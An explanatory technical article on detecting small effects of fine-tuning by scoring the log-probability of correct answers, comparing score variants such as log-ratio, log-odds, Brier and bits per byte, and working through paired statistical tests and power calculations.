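# Using token log-probabilities of the correct answer instead of greedy accuracy to detect small effects of fine-tuning

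## How a fine-tuned model is scored on questions with fixed answers

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on new text. Researchers usually measure the effect by counting how many of a set of questions the model answers correctly. That count changes only when an answer changes, but the model also computes a probability for every possible answer, and these probabilities can shift without changing any answer. A researcher looking for a small effect can therefore measure the probability of the correct answer instead, normally as a logarithm.

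### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, a German title of 12 words becomes 27 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine the probability of each token after a given text.

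*Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024) introduces Book-SORT, a test on the order of passages in books. In one question, the model receives two sentences from Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, labelled Segment A and Segment B, and must say which comes first in the novel. The researchers write the start of the model's reply, "Answer: Segment", so that the next token should be A or B.

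At that point the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, the logit. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i* and $p_i$ is its probability. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, but this example uses only A, B and One (for a reply such as "Segment One"), with invented logits of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.

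| Token | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability | Log-probability (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.554 | −0.591 |
| B | 1.6 | 4.953 | 0.371 | −0.991 |
| One | 0 | 1.000 | 0.075 | −2.591 |

The third column adds up to 13.342, and dividing each entry by that sum gives the probabilities. The last column holds the natural logarithm of each probability, called the log-probability or logprob, which is measured in nats. Since no probability exceeds 1, no log-probability exceeds 0, and a value nearer to 0 means a more probable token. A rise of one nat multiplies the probability by *e*, about 2.7. Small changes in nats are close to relative changes in the probability, so a rise of 0.01 nats makes the probability about 1% larger.

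With a softmax, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. A's log-probability exceeds B's by 0.40 nats because A's logit exceeds B's by 0.40, and the third token doesn't affect this difference.

Logarithms are also convenient for answers of more than one token. The probability of "Charles Darwin" is the probability of "Charles" times the probability of "Darwin" after "Charles". If those are 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-probability of the answer is −0.693 + (−0.223) = −0.916. A computer can handle this sum accurately even for a long answer, when the product of the probabilities would be too small.

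To produce text, a program selects one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model and prompt give the same text every time. In the example it yields A. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Plain sampling would give A in about 55% of replies and B in about 37%. Jurafsky and Martin note that people mostly prefer text from sampling methods, since greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Greedy decoding is more common in tests than in ordinary use.

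### What fine-tuning changes, and what to compare it with

Jurafsky and Martin list four stages in training a modern language model: pretraining on enormous amounts of web text, instruction tuning on examples of requests and good replies, alignment with human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer. In its simplest form, fine-tuning means taking a model that has been through pretraining, and perhaps the later stages too, and repeating the pretraining procedure on new text, such as a set of novels or legal documents.

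For each token in the training text, the model computes the probability of that token given the tokens before it. The loss for that token is the negative log of this probability. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of text. Training therefore raises the same kind of quantity that a researcher measures when scoring by log-probability, but on the training text rather than the test questions.

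If the training text contained the prompt from the three-token example with B as the next token, the loss would be 0.991. Its derivative with respect to each logit is that token's probability, minus 1 for the correct token, which gives 0.554 for A, −0.629 for B and 0.075 for One. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so B's logit rises, A's falls by a little less, and One's hardly changes. Each step is small, and A may well stay more probable than B after many steps.

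In a real network, a training step changes the logits only by changing the weights, which also produce the logits for every other prompt. Training on a novel therefore shifts answer probabilities on questions that aren't in the novel, often in ways nobody planned.

Comparing a model only before and after fine-tuning can show that fine-tuning as a whole changed the score. It can't show whether the change came from the content of the new text, its format, the length of the samples, or just the extra training. To isolate the effect of the content, a researcher fine-tunes a second copy of the model, called a matched control, in the same way but without the material in question, and then compares the two copies. Pink and colleagues trained a matched control without the books.

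### Scoring the same question in two ways

Tests with fixed answers exist because free text is hard to grade. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. A short list of allowed answers avoids this problem, but *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) showed that models can often answer questions from popular multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. It argued for free-form answers instead, with a second model comparing each one to a reference. A fixed list is still useful for work with log-probabilities because it determines in advance which probabilities to look at.

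Greedy scoring compares the model's most probable answer with the correct one. If B is correct in the example, the question scores 0 because the most probable token is A. It would score 1 if the most probable token were B. Greedy accuracy is the average of these scores over all questions. Sebastian Raschka, who writes tutorials on language models, illustrates the calculation with MMLU, a widely used test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, where 14,000 correct answers give an accuracy of 87.5%.

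Likelihood scoring records the probability the model assigns to each allowed answer, whether or not the model would have produced it. In the example, A has probability 0.554 and B has 0.371. These sum to 0.925 because the rest of the probability is on the token "One". B's share of the 0.925 is 0.40.

When the allowed answers are longer than one token, the program runs the model once for each candidate answer, a procedure Biderman and colleagues describe in detail. In each run, the model processes the question and the candidate as a single text, which gives its probabilities at every position. The program then adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the question and the answer's earlier tokens. The model doesn't generate any text, because the program supplies the earlier tokens of each candidate itself, a technique called teacher forcing. If every answer is a single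 letter, one run is enough to score all of them.

Benchmarks differ in which tokens they score. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a benchmark of Arabic and Islamic culture, scores only the letter of each option, so that the length of the options can't bias the result. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher mathematics, adds up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens and corrects for length.

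The two kinds of scoring can even rank different answers first. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives a made-up case with four options in which the correct letter is more probable than the other three, but the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is "Zygote". The question counts as right if only the four letters are compared, but wrong under greedy decoding, which would output "Zygote".

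Likelihood scoring also has practical advantages. It doesn't require extracting an answer from generated text, and *In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out that it gives meaningful results even for base models, which have only been pretrained and may not follow instructions. However, the model can't write out any reasoning before it answers. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which anyone can compute from an open-weight model's published weights but many commercial services don't provide. For this reason, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* used likelihoods for open-weight models and generated text for closed ones.

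Most tests that compute these probabilities then discard them. *PalmX 2025* converts the options' scores into a probability distribution, selects the most probable option, and counts it as right or wrong. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* also takes the highest-scoring option. This works for ranking models, but it loses information that could help detect a small change. Researchers who want the finer measure often already have it in the test's intermediate output.

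### A change that accuracy does not record

Now suppose that fine-tuning raises the logit of B, the correct answer, from 1.60 to 1.84 and leaves the other two logits alone.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of A | 0.554 | 0.503 |
| Probability of B (correct) | 0.371 | 0.429 |
| Probability of One | 0.075 | 0.068 |
| B's share of A and B together | 0.401 | 0.460 |
| Log of that share (nats) | −0.913 | −0.776 |
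| Greedy score | 0 | 0 |

The correct answer's share rose from 0.40 to 0.46, and the log of the share rose by about 0.14 nats. Greedy accuracy does not change, because A is still the most probable answer. Fine-tuning closed more than half of the gap between the logits of A and the correct answer, but if thousands of test questions all started from these numbers and shifted the same way, accuracy would still be zero. This is a sub-threshold shift, meaning a change in the probabilities too small to change which answer comes first.

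Real questions start with different scores, and fine-tuning raises some scores and lowers others by different amounts. We therefore need statistics to judge whether the average has changed, and four statistical terms come up often.

- The standard error of an average is a measure of how much that average would typically vary if the researcher repeated the measurement on a fresh sample. Here the sample is usually the questions. Biderman and colleagues warn that this kind of uncertainty differs from the variation between repeated runs of the model on the same questions.
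- A paired comparison scores two models on the same questions and analyses the difference question by question, so that a question which is hard for both models does not blur the result.
- The p-value, as a lecture from Charles University (2021) defines it, is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, which here means that there is no real difference between the models.
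- The effect size is the magnitude of the difference itself, for example 0.14 nats or two percentage points of accuracy.

The last two are easy to confuse. With enough questions, even a tiny difference produces a very small p-value. A Stata Press textbook on logistic regression cautions that a small p-value does not make an effect practically important, especially in large samples.

If the correct answers appear slightly more probable after fine-tuning, researchers still have to work out whether the change is real, what caused it, and whether it matters for the model's behaviour. A paired comparison with a standard error helps establish whether the change is real, but a p-value cannot identify the cause without a suitable control. In the Book-SORT experiment, accuracy showed no effect of training on the books, while log-probabilities showed a very small one that Pink and colleagues could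 not confidently attribute to the books. A higher probability also need not change behaviour, because a model whose greedy answer to a question is A both before and after fine-tuning still writes A under greedy decoding.

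## The log-ratio score and its alternatives

Researchers can turn the probabilities on one question into a score in several ways, and different scores can lead to different conclusions about whether fine-tuning changed anything. Here *p(y)* is the probability of the correct answer, *W* is the summed probability of the wrong allowed answers, and *M* is *p(y)* + *W*. In the earlier example with B correct, *p(y)* was 0.371, *W* was 0.554 and *M* was 0.925.

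| Score | Formula | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw log-probability | log *p(y)* | How probable the correct answer is among everything the model could write |
| Renormalised probability, *q* | *p(y)* / *M* | The correct answer's share of the allowed answers |
| Log-ratio score, *r* | log(*p(y)* / *M*) | The same share on a log scale |
| Log-odds, *l* | log(*p(y)* / *W*) | The correct answer against all the wrong ones together |
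| Margin | *p(y)* minus the largest wrong probability | The lead over the closest rival |
| Brier score | Sum over allowed answers of (1 or 0, minus *q* for that answer)² | Squared distance from a perfect forecast (lower is better) |
| Bits per byte | −log₂ *p(y)* / length in bytes | Raw log-probability in bits, with the sign reversed, per byte of text (lower is better) |

The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and its target, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. With two options, the score is 2(1 − *q*)², where *q* is the probability of the correct answer.

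Pink and colleagues used the log-ratio score for Book-SORT, with the probabilities of A and B in the denominator. Names for the other scores vary between papers. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) calls *p(y)* the answer probability and *q* the conditional answer probability. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls them "correct prob" and "norm correct prob", and the table uses its definition of the margin. Bits per byte normally applies to whole documents. *TokEval* (2026), a test suite for tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), divides by bytes because the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer.

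Any score that involves *M* or *W* depends on the list of allowed answers. Adding "One" to the list in the earlier example would lower B's share from 0.401 to 0.371 even though the model is unchanged. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) therefore prescribes one list for every model, before and after fine-tuning. Its models do addition, and the list runs from 2 to 36, although the correct sums only go up to 18. The probability on numbers above 18 measures how far a fabricated training text has moved a model away from correct arithmetic.

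Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "A" and for "A" with a space in front, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that there is a case for scoring either. If fine-tuning moves probability from one variant to the other, a score based on only one will shift even though the answer hasn't changed. For words such as "leaf", which have the same two variants, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) takes the larger of the two probabilities. Adding them is more exact, since the model can write only one of the two at a given position. Pink and colleagues' description of their denominator, "all answers that can be mapped to either A or B", fits that approach.

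### How the log-ratio score relates to the log-odds

Dividing the top and bottom of the log-ratio score by *p(y)* gives

$$r = \log\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+W} = -\log\left(1+\frac{W}{p(y)}\right)$$

The log-odds are the log of *p(y)*/*W*, so *W*/*p(y)* equals $e^{-l}$, and

$$r = -\log\left(1+e^{-l}\right)$$

Since $e^{-l}$ is always positive, *r* is always below 0, and it approaches 0 only as the probability of the wrong answers approaches 0. When two options are equally likely, *l* is 0 and *r* is log(1/2), or −0.693. When four are, *r* is log(1/4), or −1.386.

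On a single question, the two scores always move in the same direction but by different amounts. The slope of *r* against *l* is 1 − *q*, the share of probability on the wrong answers.

| Log-odds | Correct answer's share | Log-ratio score | Rise in *r* when *l* rises by 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 | 0.002 |

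An average of log-ratio scores hardly changes when the log-odds shift on questions that the model already answers correctly with high confidence. An average of log-odds counts these shifts in full, which can also be a problem. If the correct answer's share rises from 0.99 to 0.999 on one question, the log-odds rise by 2.3 nats. That is as much as shifts of 0.1 nats on 23 other questions combined, though few researchers would call that one change more interesting than the other 23.

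Both scores can fall without limit when the model is confidently wrong, so a few such questions can dominate either average. The Brier score is bounded, but it barely changes when the correct answer's share is close to zero. If that share doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, the log-ratio score rises by 0.69 nats, while the Brier score only falls from 1.996 to 1.992.

With two single-token options, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits. In the earlier example, the log-odds therefore rose by 0.24, while the log-ratio score rose by 0.14.

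### From log-probability to accuracy

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) treats these scores as stages in one calculation that starts with the raw log-probability of the correct answer and ends with accuracy.

1. Exponentiating the log-probability gives the raw probability. This loses nothing on a single question, though it changes the average over many. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts for as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 on the log scale, and for almost nothing on the probability scale.
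2. Dividing by *M* gives the renormalised probability. This discards the total probability on the allowed answers. Probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0002 give the same shares as 0.54 and 0.36.
3. Taking the largest share gives the top answer. This discards the size of the lead, and every sub-threshold shift with it.
4. Comparing the top answer with the correct one gives a 1 or a 0, which discards which wrong answer came first.

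The third step depends on how probability is divided among the wrong answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' example, the correct choice on a four-way question has a probability of 0.4. The question counts as right if the other three choices each have 0.2, but wrong if one of them has all of the remaining 0.6. The correct choice is certain to rank first only when its probability is above 0.5.

To measure how much the steps weaken the link between score and training compute, the same researchers correlated the two on each question, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 with raw log-probabilities. Renormalising cut that share to about 40%, and converting to accuracy reduced it further.

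Raw log-probability still isn't necessarily the best measure of a model's knowledge. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect choices tend to rise together with more training. A larger model is better at predicting plausible text of all kinds, including wrong answers. Renormalising removes this shared rise, so some of the correlation it destroys was not specific to the correct answer.

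### A model that has only learned the format

Suppose a base model often begins its reply with something other than a letter. On a question with two allowed answers, A (correct) and B, it assigns a probability of 0.30 to A, 0.20 to B and 0.50 to everything else. After fine-tuning on unrelated multiple-choice questions, it assigns 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. The last column of the table shows a different change, in which B becomes less probable and A's probability stays the same.

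| | Before | Format learned | B less probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities of A, B and the rest | 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.54, 0.36, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 |
| Total on allowed answers | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Raw log-probability | −1.204 | −0.616 | −1.204 |
| Renormalised probability | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Log-ratio score | −0.511 | −0.511 | −0.288 |
| Log-odds | 0.405 | 0.405 | 1.099 |
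| Margin | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.125 |
| Bits per byte | 1.74 | 0.89 | 1.74 |

Learning the format multiplied both letters' probabilities by 1.8, so the raw log-probability of A rose by log 1.8, or 0.59 nats. B's rose by exactly as much, and a researcher would have seen the same gain if B had been correct. The log-ratio score and the log-odds compare the answers with each other, so the common factor cancels and neither score moves. The raw score is the sum of two parts:

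$$\log p(y) = \log M + r$$

Here the whole gain is in log *M*. In the last column, the changes in the two parts cancel. The model favours A over B more strongly, so the log-ratio score rises by 0.22 nats, but the raw log-probability of A stays the same because the probability that B lost went to text outside the list.

The margin is also misleading. It grew from 0.10 to 0.18 even though the model's preference between A and B didn't change, and if B had been correct it would have gone from −0.10 to −0.18. Greedy accuracy over the whole vocabulary has the same problem as in the "Zygote" case. If the word "The" had a probability of 0.35 before fine-tuning, the model's answer would go from wrong to right with the same preference between A and B.

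The two parts also change separately in real models. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested six models on three benchmarks, changing the prompt rather than the weights. Listing the options in the prompt greatly increased the total probability on them, but accuracy dropped substantially for some models, such as OPT 30B. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports a related result from fine-tuning. Training very small models to write the correct answer's label made them better at that, but it didn't reliably improve how they ranked the full text of the answers.

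A general rise in the probability of replying with a letter can't explain the small shift in Book-SORT, as long as it raised the probabilities of A and B by the same factor.

### Answers of several tokens

Every extra token lowers the summed log-probability of an answer, so longer answers tend to lose to shorter ones. Many researchers correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens, *n*:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(a_t \mid \text{question}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

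*LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data into a model's answers, exponentiates this average to get the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and reports it alongside accuracy.

The correction can reverse a ranking. "Charles Darwin" had token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 in the earlier example. If the other option is "Newton", a single token with a probability of 0.45, Newton leads on the summed score (−0.799 against −0.916), but Darwin leads on the average per token (−0.458 against −0.799). "Darwin" is easy to predict after "Charles", which raises the average. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found this effect in a test of English verb forms. After the early stages of training, singular verbs of two tokens always had a higher average than plural verbs of one token, and the paper concludes that the correction is too strong.

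The geometric means in the Darwin example, 0.632 and 0.45, add up to more than 1, so they can't both be probabilities of competing answers. Qian and colleagues point out more generally that only uncorrected scores give the model's true probabilities.

Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the dependence on the tokenizer. *Punching Above Their Weight* found that this often worked better on the HellaSwag and PIQA benchmarks, though not for every training method. The phrase "per character" needs a formula beside it, because Qian and colleagues divide the log-probability by the length, while the definitions in *DataDecide* divide the probability itself. The simplest solution is to give every option the same number of tokens. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) did this in *Anosognosia in LLMs* when they asked models which numerical precision a text came from, with options such as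 "16-bit", so they could use the plain sum.

In a comparison before and after fine-tuning, the length correction matters less for bias than for scale. The correct answer has the same length both times, so dividing by *n* shrinks the shift in its log-probability by a factor of *n*. With two options of ten tokens each, a rise of 0.5 nats in the summed log-odds becomes 0.05 in the corrected ones. An effect size in nats is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states the normalisation. Bits per byte also rescales the shift, and it complicates comparisons across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that Khmer script typically takes three bytes per character where Latin script takes one, so a Khmer text gets a lower figure than an English one of the same total probability.

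Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used length-normalised scoring in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They fine-tuned ten open-weight models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, for example that one is incapable. The test had 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. Without generating any text, they computed the average log-probability per token of every reply and took the highest as the model's choice. On the parts of the test that the training material didn't cover, the models chose the trained belief on 31% to 41% of items, up from 16.7%.

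The six replies to each situation were similar in length, which limits how much the length correction could have distorted the choice. Wu and colleagues counted choices instead of reporting the scores. This was enough to detect a shift of 14 to 24 percentage points, but it could have missed a much smaller one.

### Several wordings of one answer

A model spreads its probability over every way of expressing an answer, but the test usually scores only one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) named this problem. One of its examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "Whirlpool bath", which is correct, and "Puddle", which is wrong. A model may assign most of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options, and the rarer phrase "Whirlpool bath" then scores lower than "Puddle". In another example, GPT-3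 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

Their remedy is to divide the probability of each answer by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". The log of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), and it measures how much the question raised the probability of that wording. On the largest GPT-3 model, PMI scoring increased accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 61.0% to 66.7%. On HellaSwag it reduced accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while the length-normalised score reached 77.2%.

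Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when other wordings can't change which answer ranks first. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other text. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined probability with "puddle" would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

Small shifts are not as well protected. In this example the log-ratio score is log(0.55/0.90), or −0.49. It would be −0.60 if the remaining 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", and −0.43 if it belonged to synonyms of "whirlpool bath". The top answer is the same in each case, but the scores differ by up to 0.17 nats, more than the entire shift in the earlier example. Much of this error cancels in the comparison if the split between wordings stays constant through fine-tuning, but it may not cancel if the training text changes which wording the model prefers.

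*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) isolates this effect by training matched models on equivalent knowledge in different wordings or languages, so that a gap between their scores on a standard test reflects the wording rather than the knowledge. *New News* (2025), a study of how models absorb new facts through fine-tuning, does not compare the log-probabilities of different answers, on the grounds that they partly measure the "familiarity" of a string. This objection is strongest when the options are full sentences, since fine-tuning can easily make a phrase familiar. It is weaker for the letters A and B, which have no synonyms, though a model can still prefer one letter for reasons unrelated to the question.

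A PMI-style correction can test for familiarity if the researcher recomputes the neutral probability with the fine-tuned model. Wu and colleagues ran this check on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. When they subtracted each reply's score after a neutral opening, the shift fell from more than 20 percentage points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. They took this to mean that the belief was largely independent of the situation. The drop also means that most of the shift came from some replies becoming more probable regardless of the preceding text.

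### Choosing a score

The log-ratio score and the log-odds are natural choices for testing, for example, whether training on the books helped the model tell the right order from the wrong one, because both compare the correct answer with its rivals. The log-ratio score is safer when some questions are already easy, since these can't dominate the average. The log-odds are better if shifts on easy questions matter as much as shifts on hard ones, or if the researcher wants to compare models that start at different levels.

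Raw log-probability can be used instead to test whether a particular text has become more probable at all. It needs no list of wrong answers, so it also works for memorised passages and open-ended answers. Bits per byte measures the same thing in a form that can be compared across models with different tokenizers. The margin is useful for finding questions where a small further change would alter the answer, and the Brier score is useful for judging whether a model's probabilities are good forecasts.

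No single number can distinguish all the cases in the format example, which is a good reason to report at least the log-ratio score and the total probability on the allowed answers. The raw log-probability can be calculated from these two for each question. When options differ in length, it is better to report both the summed and normalised results. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) gives both accuracies for this reason.

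Qian and colleagues show how much such choices can matter. They ranked six Norwegian models, each trained on a different collection of text, under two reasonable set-ups. One used accuracy on full-text answers, with no length correction. The other used answer probability on lettered options, corrected for length in characters. The set-ups also combined the tasks differently. The order of the models was largely reversed between the two, and the text collection that ranked first under one set-up ranked last under the other. A researcher who can choose among several scores has several chances of finding an effect, so it makes sense to name the main score before running the test.

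## Why accuracy misses small shifts and how many questions each score needs

When a question has two allowed answers, the model gets it right exactly when the log-odds of the correct answer are above zero. Fine-tuning can therefore change the result only on questions that start close enough to zero to cross it. Suppose the log-odds on a test follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the model starts at 50% accuracy, and fine-tuning raises all of them by 0.05. Only questions that started between −0.05 and 0 go from wrong to right, which is about 2% of the test. The log-odds on the other 98% rise by just as much, and accuracy registers none of it. On 500 questions the model gains ten correct answers, while the standard error of its score is about eleven. (With more than two options, the same argument applies to the correct answer's log-odds against its strongest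 rival.)

### Which answers change

Much of the direct evidence comes from quantization rather than fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and it also changes many probabilities slightly. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that a quantized model's answers were most likely to change where the original model's top two options had similar probabilities.

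Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, measured this for reward models, which give every reply a score and prefer the reply with the higher one. The difference between two replies' scores, *m*, has the same role here as log-odds. If quantization adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to *m*, the preference reverses with probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

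where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pair one σ from zero flips 16% of the time, and a pair three σ away about 0.1% of the time. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 89% and 100% of the flips came from pairs less than two σ from zero. The formula somewhat overestimated the total number of flips in all 30. It did worse for language models acting as judges, some of which flipped preferences at distances where normal noise almost never would.

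Flips also go in both directions, and accuracy records only the net change. One of the reward models, built on Llama-3.2-1B, went from 88.41% to 88.38% on 2,985 pairs because 60 preferences became wrong and 59 became right. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, report a larger case, in which 436 of 31,275 questions got worse but the net change was only six.

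Even counting flipped answers misses most of the change in a model's scores. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) asked a model 9,000 yes/no questions about images, and 4-bit quantization changed only 265 of its answers. They also measured how far quantization moved the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores towards the gap the model produces without the real image. The average shift was eight times as large at 4 bits as at 8 bits, although accuracy differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. A threshold can also exaggerate a change. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) prove that a thresholded score can jump while the underlying confidence changes smoothly.

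### Variance between questions and within a question

A score needs many questions if it is noisy relative to the shift it should detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger population and splits the noise into two parts. The model's score on a question is an expected score *x* plus a random deviation, whose variance on question *i* is $\sigma_i^2$. With *n* independent questions, the variance of the average score is

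$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

The first term in a score's variance comes from differences between questions, some of which are harder than others. The second comes from variation within a question, because a model that samples its answers may be right on one try and wrong on the next. Asking more questions reduces both terms, but repeating the same questions reduces only the second. Scoring the probability of the correct answer removes the second term, because that probability equals the average score over infinitely many tries.

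In Miller's example, the probability of the correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a true/false test.

| Score on each question | Variance between questions | Variance within a question | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sampled answer | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Average of four sampled answers | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 |
| Greedy answer | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 |

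Greedy decoding also removes the variance within each question, but it rounds every probability to 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions, so the total is as high as for one sampled answer. Rounding can also shift the average. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, they average 2/3, but greedy accuracy is 3/4.

In Miller's example, using the probability instead of greedy accuracy cuts the variance from 1/4 to 1/12, but it reduces the number of questions needed to detect a small shift by only a quarter, because the shift also changes the probability less. A small rise of δ in every question's log-odds raises the average probability by δ/6 and greedy accuracy by δ/4. The number of questions needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the change, which is 3/δ² for the probability and 4/δ² for accuracy. Most of the advantage of a continuous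 score comes from combining it with a paired comparison.

### Comparing two models question by question

Comparing two models question by question cancels the variation in question difficulty that affects both. In Miller's notation, this paired comparison lowers the variance of the difference between their average scores by $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B)/n$ compared with treating the two results as independent.

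Miller's example has two models with evenly spread answer probabilities and a correlation of 0.5 between them. Pairing cuts the variance per question from 1/6 to 1/9, so detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 969 questions. A lightly fine-tuned model's answer probabilities usually correlate much more strongly with those of the original model. With a correlation of 0.95, the same formula gives 73 questions.

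*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed to compare accuracy by a median factor of 2.15, across 40 comparisons between five open-weight models. Most of these comparisons were between different models, so pairing should help more when comparing two fine-tuned copies of one model.

For accuracy, the standard paired method is McNemar's test. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the first model answers correctly, and *c* the number that only the second does. The test statistic is

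$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't appear in the formula. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the test asks whether the tosses are too lopsided. For the Llama-based reward model with 60 changes against 59, the statistic is 1/119, or less than 0.01.

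Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that removing every question on which the models agree does not change the test's power. They used an exact one-sided version of the test to look for damage from quantization and similar changes. With about 25,000 questions, it detected a drop in accuracy of 0.79 percentage points in one version of Llama-3.1 8B (p = 0.00002). That version disagreed with the original model on 9.0% of questions. Another version disagreed on 8.7%, but its disagreements were evenly balanced between gains and losses, and its accuracy had not fallen.

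For log-odds, the usual choice is the paired *t*-test. The researcher computes the change $d_i$ in the log-odds on each question and divides the average change by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the changes. With a few hundred questions or more, a value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. McNemar's test is nearly the same calculation, but with every change rounded to −1, 0 or 1, and most are rounded to 0.

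### A worked power calculation

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists. For a paired comparison, Kotawala gives the number of questions needed as

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the average difference, σ_D is the standard deviation of the differences, and the two *z* values come from the normal distribution. For 80% power at the 5% level they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. The formula assumes independent questions, so ten questions about one passage count for less than ten about different passages.

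Suppose again that the original log-odds have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fine-tuning now raises them by 0.05 on average, but the change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently of where each question started. The *t*-test on the log-odds needs

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.3^2}{0.05^2} \approx 283$$

For McNemar's test, accuracy rises from 50% to 51.9%. About 5.7% of questions go from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong, so the models disagree on 9.4%. The variance of the rounded differences is the share of disagreements minus the square of the gain in accuracy, which gives

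$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.094 - 0.0191^2}{0.0191^2} \approx 2{,}010$$

On 500 questions, we expect about 28 improvements and 19 losses. McNemar's statistic is then 1.7, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, although the shift is real. The *t*-test would detect the shift in more than 95% of such experiments.

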